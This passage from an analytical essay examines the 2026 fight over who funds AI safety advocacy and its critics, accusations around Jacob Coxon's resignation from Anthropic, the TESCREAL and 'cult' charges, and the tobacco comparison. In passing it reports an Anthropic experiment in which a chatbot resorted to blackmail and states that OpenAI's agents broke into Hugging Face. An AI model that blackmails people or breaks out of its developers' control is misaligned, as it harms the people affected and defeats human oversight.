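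Other groups have similar programs. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time deal with AI's impact on society. That could mean lost jobs as well as extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work. Weiss-Blatt adds that Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, which both make animated educational videos. Kurzgesagt also covers subjects such as black holes and the immune system, so the size of its grant doesn't show how much was spent on videos about AI.

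Sponsors reach a creator's audience but don't necessarily change the creator's mind. Hank Green, the best-known face of SciShow, took ControlAI's money for his channel and still leans toward thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the worst exaggeration comes from the competition for views. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. Few people watched it. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

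Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor in AI companies, makes a milder charge than Sacks. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organizations that survey the public to find which message will turn it against AI. He cites a large British study, which found that talk of extinction had mostly failed, that warfare and the environment worked better, and that job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Anyone who chooses a grievance because it tests well deserves less trust on that subject. But the study also gives some reason to doubt Sacks's charge, because the donors he describes had concentrated on extinction, the message that mostly failed. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now promote AI safety, also found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses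 and damage to relationships.

The industry's allies also pay for messages. Build American AI, an advocacy group that wants a single national AI policy, hired the marketing agency SM4 to recruit influencers. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign when the agency pitched it to her. The agency was offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat. An agency employee said the aim was to shift the debate subtly. OpenAI acted more directly when it bought TBPN, a live technology show that runs for three hours a day, on 2 April 2026, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026).

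Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at news organizations and helps to pay them, with money from Open Philanthropy among others. In a Fox News article, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, Briceno (2026) complained that Time and The Verge had not told readers about the arrangement. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, calls the arrangement an influence operation in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* and argues that whoever pays for a beat will eventually shape it. The complaint about disclosure is fair, because readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. To prove the accusation of influence, a critic would need to find a story that a donor had changed, or show that the reporters Tarbell places write differently from colleagues on the same beat.

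### Did someone orchestrate Coxon's exit?

Jacob Coxon was suspected of being part of a paid campaign within days of his resignation in September 2026. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it, and two later accounts were more specific.

Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and thinks safety advocates exaggerate its dangers. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. The next year, according to the conservative Capital Research Center, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact sum is "online gossip", since the records no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity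 in the same movement, has long advised people who worry about AI to take jobs at the leading companies and change them from within. He infers that Coxon was already a believer when he joined the industry, and that he deliberately timed his departure.

If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon was already alarmed when he started the job. That makes him a weaker witness in one respect, because he may have seen what he expected to see, whereas alarm caused by what he saw at work would be new evidence. The same dates make it less likely that anybody paid him to say what he said. Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon had also already spent his scholarship, and he gave up stock options by leaving when he did.

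The second account came from Pirate Wires, an outlet popular on the technology industry's right wing. Its post survives in a copy that SmokingJoe (2026) put on the forum Free Republic, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organization, but anonymous sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a PR firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source, who claimed direct knowledge, said that the firm had also booked Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

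The booking of Soares is the more important detail, because it would mean that the firm knew what was coming. The claim comes from one unnamed person. Even if it is accurate, it shows that people planned the publicity, not that they planned the resignation. Whistleblowers often get such help. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, had help from a PR firm, and her documents were genuine. But Coxon produced no documents, and his account of what colleagues say in private depends on his word, so a false statement about who was helping him would damage his credibility more than it would have damaged Haugen's.

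### The mirror charge

Tyler Johnston asked who was behind the attacks on Coxon and his allies. Johnston runs The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and publishes the newsletter Model Republic. Earlier in 2026 he had looked into an odd email to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. The sender claimed to be a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, asked loaded questions, and already had a title for an article supposedly not yet written. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Johnston concluded that AI had probably written the email, and that the news site was largely AI-generated and had ties to a PR firm.

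In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had spread the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing the testing organization METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had existed for a long time, and each spiked right after Coxon's thread. METR probably drew attention because Dario Amodei's essay on pacing had recommended it as an evaluator.

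Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry, its political organizations and the White House. The political organizations included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The group also included the *All-In* podcast and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that finances some of this advocacy. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Johnston concluded that the accusation of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

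His method can show that people with an interest in the outcome were loud, but it is much weaker evidence that they coordinated. He searched for attacks and then looked at who had made them, so he was bound to find attackers. He did not run the same analysis on accounts that praised Coxon, where he would surely have found many people whose salaries come from Coefficient's grants. One would also expect a sudden spike without any coordination when a thread with 173 million views gives everyone the same thing to argue about. A tie to the industry doesn't show that someone was paid to post either, because an investor in AI companies has his own reasons to dislike a proposal to slow them down.

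Johnston is a party to the quarrel, but he reported evidence against his own thesis. Some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, among them Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype. Johnston also granted that many well-funded groups promote the case for AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

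### OpenAI's subpoenas

A year earlier, in 2025, Johnston had been the target of a search for hidden sponsors. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from turning into a more conventional business. OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. They included Johnston's Midas Project and Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk on one issue.

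A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Calvin at his home one August evening. When Calvin made this public in October, he said that OpenAI had asked about Musk and had also demanded his private messages about California's SB 53, a bill Encode supported, including messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it was fair to ask who was funding a safety group that had chosen to side with Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great".

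Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund them, and Encode refused to hand over any documents. Nothing OpenAI has made public from the subpoenas contradicts them. The critics' explanation, that OpenAI meant to intimidate them, is also hard to prove, since a company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly behind a brief. But OpenAI also demanded messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's case, and this is the best reason to think it wanted more than the name of a donor.

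### The money side by side

The sums that people quote in this argument cover different years and different activities. The table puts the main ones on the same footing.

| Donor | Recipient | Purpose | Year | Sum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Moskovitz and Tuna) | 226 grants | AI safety work of all kinds, from research to advocacy | 2025 | $400 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
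| Donors advised by Longview Philanthropy | Various | The same | 2025 | $60 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | 89 grants | Mostly reducing extinction risk | 2025 | $35 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Buterin | Future of Life Institute | General funds | 2021 | $665 million | Techdirt |
| Future of Life Institute | Video makers and other creators | Media about AI safety | 2026, planned | $100,000 a month | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
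| Anthropic | Public First | Political groups that favor regulation | 2026 | $20 million | Pixel Envy |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others | Leading the Future | Political groups that oppose state AI laws | 2025 | $125 million | Pixel Envy |
| Leading the Future's network | Build American AI | Campaign for a single national policy | From 2025 | $10 million | Pixel Envy |
| Build American AI, through SM4 | TikTok creators | Videos about the threat from China | 2026 | $5,000 a video, offered | Pixel Envy |

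Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which plans to work through two super PACs, hoped to raise at least $50 million.

Which side looks richer depends on what one counts. Donors gave several times as much for AI safety in 2025 as Leading the Future raised, but most of that money was not for politics or publicity. In electoral politics, the industry had two and a half times as much as Public First hoped to raise. The table also understates the industry's resources. Meta has financed its own super PACs, Sacks has started one, and the companies routinely pay lobbyists and buy advertising.

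Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability. She blames the money on both sides for polarizing the field. She says policymakers now treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### What money can explain

Funding explains a good deal about who gets heard. A decade of grants produced researchers, policy analysts and spokespeople, some of whom later worked in AI companies and in government. When Coxon's thread appeared, people were ready to explain it on television. Without Moskovitz's and Tallinn's money, there would probably be fewer such people, and fewer reports for journalists to quote.

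For the same reason, one shouldn't count the organizations on Weiss-Blatt's map as independent sources. If a single donor finds and funds a hundred groups that share its worries, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred groups that reached the same view independently. The same applies to the accounts in Johnston's study that repeat one another's attacks and share backers.

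The source of the funding doesn't determine whether the warnings are true. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some rich people take a risk seriously is no argument against it. Michael Bloomberg's foundation has committed more than $1 billion since 2007 to turning people against tobacco. That is also a small group of donors spending about a billion dollars to build public distrust of an industry, and smoking does cause cancer. The same reasoning applies to the backlash. Andreessen Horowitz would profit if legislators decided that existing liability law was enough, but finding out whether it is enough requires studying how courts have applied it.

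Sacks's claim is about the causes of public opinion, so timing matters more than motive. If the donors had manufactured the distrust, it should have grown when they began to address the public. Open Philanthropy and the others had been making grants for years before most Americans had a view on AI. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The open letters and many frightening headlines appeared in the same months, some of them the work of groups these donors support, so the campaign may have caused part of the increase. But the Future of Life Institute did not start its program for creators until 2025, and the sponsored videos with millions of views date from the same period, too late to have caused the jump in 2023.

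The public's concerns don't fit the theory any better. Adelstein said that most people's fears, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". A campaign about extinction also wouldn't explain the local fights over data centres.

Coxon's resignation had a much larger effect than any paid message. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI rose more in the public's list of concerns in the week after his thread than in the whole previous year. The thread had roughly a hundred times as many views as ControlAI's most successful sponsored videos. Good publicists may have helped it spread, but the head of alignment science at Anthropic also replied that the warning was correct, which is much harder for a PR firm to arrange than an interview.

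## Is AI safety a cult or a political ideology?

Critics who object to AI safety's donors often object to its beliefs too, and by September 2026 the left and the right were describing those beliefs in similar words. On the left, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher who used to share many of effective altruism's ideas, called the movement "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Six days later Axios described a memo, then circulating in the White House, that portrayed the movement as a cultish fringe. The two authors agree on little else. Torres thinks the movement's ideas descend from eugenics, while the memo's author thinks they neglect Americans.

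### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven movements they regard as one bundle. Torres described each movement that year in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Movement | Central idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits, for example by living indefinitely | Nick Bostrom, a philosopher |
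| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation; the first organized form of transhumanism, now mostly defunct | Max More, a philosopher |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change faster than people can comprehend | Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and upload their minds | Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who accused Coxon of media-hacking |
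| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can | William MacAskill, a philosopher |
| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously, because most people who will ever live may live then | Bostrom and MacAskill |

The historical part of the argument concerns eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Later transhumanists preferred individual choice to state control, and genetic technology to selective breeding, but Torres considers this a form of eugenics too. Torres also cites Bostrom, who in the 1990s sent the Extropians' mailing list a racist email that he has since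 repudiated. Bostrom also listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others as a risk to humanity's future.

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that this tradition supplied the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can. They say that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread among the people building it, and that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power.

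In this account, safety research belongs to the same project. AGI is supposed to bring abundance, immortality and the settlement of space, and longtermists founded the field of AI safety to make sure it becomes a "God" and not a "demon". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the institute Gebru founded, adds that the movement uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". Gebru and Torres advise researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. That would rule out building superintelligence, which is close to what many safety advocates want.

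Torres is most afraid of what longtermists might be willing to sacrifice. Bostrom has written that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. On that figure, reducing extinction risk by one part in 10^40, an amount too small to ever measure, would save 10^18 expected lives, over a hundred million times the present population. Someone who acted on this calculation could justify doing almost anything to people alive today. Torres quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to repopulate the Earth, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars.

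### Where the bundle comes apart

Brennan made the main reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people would die because of delay, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

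But people can share a few assumptions without holding the same ideology. Many effective altruists who worry about AI have no interest in becoming posthuman, and others give their money to malaria charities. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Globaia, which adapted the paper for a general audience, notes that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all of these beliefs. Torres's own definition in Truthdig is less careful and makes guilt by association hard to avoid, because it counts anyone "linked to more than one" of the movements as a TESCREAList. The examples include Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried.

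The TESCREAL bundle also includes people on both sides of the quarrel over extinction. Andreessen once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, and Goertzel thinks safety advocates exaggerate. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why some rich people want to build AGI, and their thesis may help to do that, but it can't explain why some of them expect AGI to kill everyone while others expect it to cure every disease.

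Brennan argues that this disagreement is about facts. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll is about 800 million people, which is alarming even without counting future generations. Longtermism matters only when the probability is tiny, and Brennan says hardly anyone has reorganized their life around a tiny probability. This is a good answer to the charge that fear of AI depends on strange moral arithmetic. But Brennan goes too far in adding that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much risk of nuclear war they would accept to avert it, and Yudkowsky's answer depended on how he values the far future.

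Other critics on the left care more about whom the ideas serve than where they came from. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Trump administration took up the subject within a week of Coxon's resignation. In mid-September an X account belonging to the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the post as part of a wider campaign of memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering,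 told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

The memo followed about a week later. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The memo asserts that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot".

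The memo then lists things that would alarm a conservative reader, including abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds". It doesn't directly tie Amodei to any of them, and it mentions Bankman-Fried without linking him to them, so readers have to make the connection themselves. Two Oxford philosophers, MacAskill and Toby Ord, began the movement in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Amodei was not a founder.

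The line about foreigners is half right. Effective altruists generally value lives abroad as much as lives at home, and much of their money goes to poor countries because a dollar saves more lives there. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay about a drowning child helped inspire the movement's founders, answered the memo in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) pointed to $1.4 billion in donations, which should save over 340,000 lives. This refutes the idea that the movement prefers shrimp to people, but it won't satisfy the memo's author, because most of those people are foreigners. Singer and the memo's author disagree about what Americans owe to people in other countries, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

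The charge that safety advocates are "woke" is weaker. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states, and Tyler Johnston found people tying AI safety to the "woke left" after Coxon's thread. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites the best evidence for the charge, a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left. Some effective altruists have also argued for open borders. But "woke" usually refers to a preoccupation with racism and other discrimination, and the researchers who study discrimination by AI mostly belong to the rival camp. Gebru, one of those researchers, says the movement carries on the racism of the eugenicists. Respondents to the 2024 survey were 75% white and 68.8% male.

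A separate brief against Amodei, of unknown origin, reached the White House a few days after the memo. It accused him of having "deep Democratic ties" and a record of attacking Trump (Curi, 2026, *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*). Trump had dinner with him anyway (Constantin, 2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*).

### What effective altruists built

The memo is partly right about the pipeline. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, appeared in First Monday alongside the TESCREAL paper and examines four of the field's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that ideas from effective altruism and longtermism are foundational to the field, and that the field's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.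 A student might read about AI risk on LessWrong, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, train on a program funded by Open Philanthropy, and then join Anthropic alongside colleagues who had done the same.

The social ties were close from early on. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both men worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whom he later married.

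Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from effective altruism (EA). In 2025 Daniela Amodei said of the term "effective altruist", "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps to write the principles Anthropic gives Claude, says the movement is "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member. They can decide what to call themselves, but Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders, and declining the label doesn't undo those ties. Torres overstates them by calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization", since the company now employs thousands of people and answers to shareholders.

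Critics on both sides bring up Bankman-Fried. After a lunch with MacAskill in 2012, he went into finance to give his earnings away, and he became the movement's most famous donor before his conviction for fraud. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) is partly right, because his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was an early investor in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024. The "spiritual" part of the claim doesn't fit the dates, because Amodei was discussing AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, six years before FTX existed.

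Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, but they did so after the exchange collapsed. Time reported in 2023 that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. This is good evidence that they judged him badly, but it isn't evidence about AI.

### Worried people outside the movement

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than effective altruism. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had not really intended. The movement later made working on this danger a profession.

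Some of the movement's harshest critics share its fear of AI. Futrelle (2026) attacked the movement for excesses "far worse" than doomerism in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, nine days after telling readers of The Nation to be afraid of AI. Torres, another critic, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Religious and conservative figures have joined in too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The institute belongs to the network on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map, so the statement was not independent of that network, but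 Bannon is clearly not an effective altruist. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, which is far more people than the tens of thousands of effective altruists worldwide.

### What "cult" would mean

Scholars of religion often avoid the word "cult" because people mostly use it as an insult. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied political indoctrination in China, defined it more exactly in his essay *Cult Formation*. He looked for a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by those at the top.

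Neither effective altruism nor AI safety has a cult leader. Yudkowsky comes closest, but many people who learned about AI risk from him went to work for the companies he wants to shut down. Coercion is also hard to find in the movement as a whole. People leave it, and some, like Torres, make a career of denouncing it. Torres has received death threats. Brennan condemns them and says that no respected thinker in these movements supports harassment. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of their movement. Cults don't usually pay for criticism, though a cynic might reply that the judges would prefer criticism they found easy to accept.

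There is more evidence of exploitation. Members who pledge a tenth of their income give it to charities, not to the leaders, so the donations are not part of that evidence. But Time reported in 2023 that women in the movement had described sexual harassment, in a community where the same few people might control someone's job, housing and friendships. Torres also cites a former member's account that leaders tried out a system for rating people, which deducted points for an IQ below 120. These are serious complaints about an insular and status-conscious subculture, but people have made similar ones about universities and churches that few people would call cults.

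Some small groups on the edge of the rationalist movement fit Lifton's description much better. Even Brennan, who defends the movement against Torres, published an essay in 2025 called *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* The most notorious of these groups, the Zizians, had fallen out with the main rationalist organizations, and the authorities have linked them to six deaths. It is fair to ask rationalists the question in Brennan's title, but not the thousands of engineers and policy analysts who work on AI safety and have had no contact with the Zizians.

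Critics who call AI safety a cult are often referring to what its adherents believe. An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares stories about AI with religious accounts of the apocalypse, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. Torres calls the TESCREAL movements a "secular religion" for similar reasons. The comparison fits writers such as Kurzweil, who promise a paradise, but it is weaker for someone like Coxon, who warned of a disaster and asked for a treaty. Wilcox (2026) uses "cultish" simply as an insult in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, which accuses Anthropic of greed for wanting to rig regulation in its own favor.

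### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also devised the statistical measure of correlation. Scientists who despise his politics can still use it every day because anyone can check that it works.

How someone came to a belief matters more when other people can't check it themselves and have to rely on that person. They then need to ask whether the person would have come to believe it even if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable researcher working alone has a 60% chance of becoming worried about AI if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Learning that one such researcher is worried should triple the odds that the danger is real. Learning that a second reached the same view independently should triple them again, to nine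 times the original odds. But if the first researcher hired the second because they already agreed, the second opinion adds no further evidence.

Much of AI safety recruited its members in this second way, so Ahmed's findings damage the field's authority more than the memo does. If an administration chooses its officials for their loyalty, they will also agree with one another about AI.

The history of eugenics is more relevant to the movement's goals than to its forecasts. No experiment can show whether posthumans ought to replace ordinary people, so it is reasonable to ask who first wanted that and whom they meant to leave out. The forecast that AI agents would escape their developers' control could be tested, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

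## How do safety advocates portray the people who dismiss them?

Safety advocates object when critics trace their fears to eugenics or a donor's money instead of answering their arguments. Yet some advocates treat their own critics in much the same way, describing people who dismiss the danger as ignorant, as paid mouthpieces or as successors to the tobacco lobby. These descriptions are fairer to some of those people than to others.

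### Salesmen and professors

Safety advocates aim their charges about money mostly at investors and executives. In the October 2025 speech that David Sacks attacked, Jack Clark of Anthropic said some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. That describes a shill, though Clark didn't use the word. In September 2026 Johnston was more specific, accusing industry insiders and political groups of "less-than-pure motivations" for arguing that AI is best left unregulated.

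"Accelerationist" is a gentler label, because some of the people it describes chose it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote "We believe in accelerationism" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. But the word doesn't fit everyone who opposes a pause. In City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?*, an AI insider fears that dire warnings will halt a technology with "immense potential", but also worries about large industrial accidents caused by misuse.

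"Hype merchant" and "grifter" suit people who sell AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this charge against both companies and safety advocates in their May 2025 book, *The AI Con*. The words make little sense as insults for an academic skeptic, since a professor who says that AI is overrated isn't promoting it.

Academics are more often accused of ignorance, dishonesty or denial. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017), then a scholar of existential risk and now a critic of the safety movement, called an article by Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, "a jumble of misconstrued ideas". Two years later Torres attacked the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* and urged readers to search it for errors that were hidden "or perhaps intentionally concealed", according to Why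 Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). "Denier" is the newest of these labels to appear in a headline, in David Futrelle's article for The Nation of 14 September 2026.

The skeptics have no agreed name for themselves. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania counts Pinker among the "smartest anti-doomers alive", a label that defines him by what he opposes.

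Advocates can also answer arguments without characterizing the people who make them. After the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk against the idea of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which summarized his case and then answered it point by point.

### The tobacco comparison

"Denier" brings to mind the companies that fought the science on smoking and on climate change. When researchers linked cigarettes to cancer in the 1950s, tobacco companies could make regulation seem premature just by persuading people that scientists were still arguing. "Doubt is our product", a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. Fossil-fuel companies later did the same with acid rain and global warming.

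Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked in a 2018 paper whether skepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand the issue better, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He took no position on whether the skeptics were right.

Baum found three hints of politicized skepticism. Some AI academics remembered funders cutting their budgets after earlier promises failed, and might play down grand predictions to protect the field. Pinker's doubts fit the story of human progress he tells in his books, though Baum had no evidence about his motives. Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, who led large technology companies, had an obvious reason to avoid regulation. But Baum found nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaign. The skeptics weren't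 buying advertisements and mostly weren't attacking the scholars they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had quoted a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it.

Baum expected a campaign to cast doubt on AI risk to work well if anyone started one. His reasons were that the people who know most about AI are often the people who build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco were also the experts on lung cancer, and that nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether AI is dangerous. Some AI companies also control the websites where people get their news.

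Part of what he described has since happened. The super PAC Leading the Future has raised industry money to oppose state AI laws, and the accounts Johnston studied attacked safety advocates personally. The comparison with tobacco is fair for a funded campaign of this kind.

Comparing them to tobacco companies or climate change deniers is unfair to most academic skeptics, because AI risk has no settled science for them to deny. Tobacco companies cast doubt on findings that researchers had established, sometimes in the companies' own laboratories. Well over 90% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. But the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so there is already real doubt among experts.

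The mathematician Timothy Gowers is a good example of honest uncertainty. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, announced an institute to apply mathematics to AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined its advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman and didn't "really know how much I ought to be worried". Gowers says he is not an expert on AI, but the experts disagree too.

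The companies' behavior doesn't match the tobacco precedent either. Cigarette makers reassured the public while some of their own scientists were alarmed, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic tells the public that his industry is dangerous. Baum allowed for this too, since he thought a company might express concern to look responsible, as polluters advertise how green they are. That may be true of some companies, but someone who reads both reassurance and alarm as signs of self-interest can't recognize an honest executive.

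Tobacco companies argued that nobody should act on the danger of smoking because nobody had proved it. The same argument is bad when applied to AI, with or without a consensus on the risk, because uncertainty about a danger isn't evidence of safety. So it is fair to ask what skeptics want governments to do, and several prominent skeptics want them to do a lot.

### Danger without doom

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, writing that he was tired of hearing safety advocates called "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He denied having called Alexander paranoid and apologized for any inadvertent offence. He said that he still thought most of the scenarios preposterous, but that attacking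 an idea is different from attacking a person.

Pinker hasn't always kept to that distinction. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

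In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He accepts that AI can do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, engineered diseases or agents that escape control, and he wants safeguards. He rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone, which he thinks spreads panic and fatalism and distracts people from dangers they can do something about.

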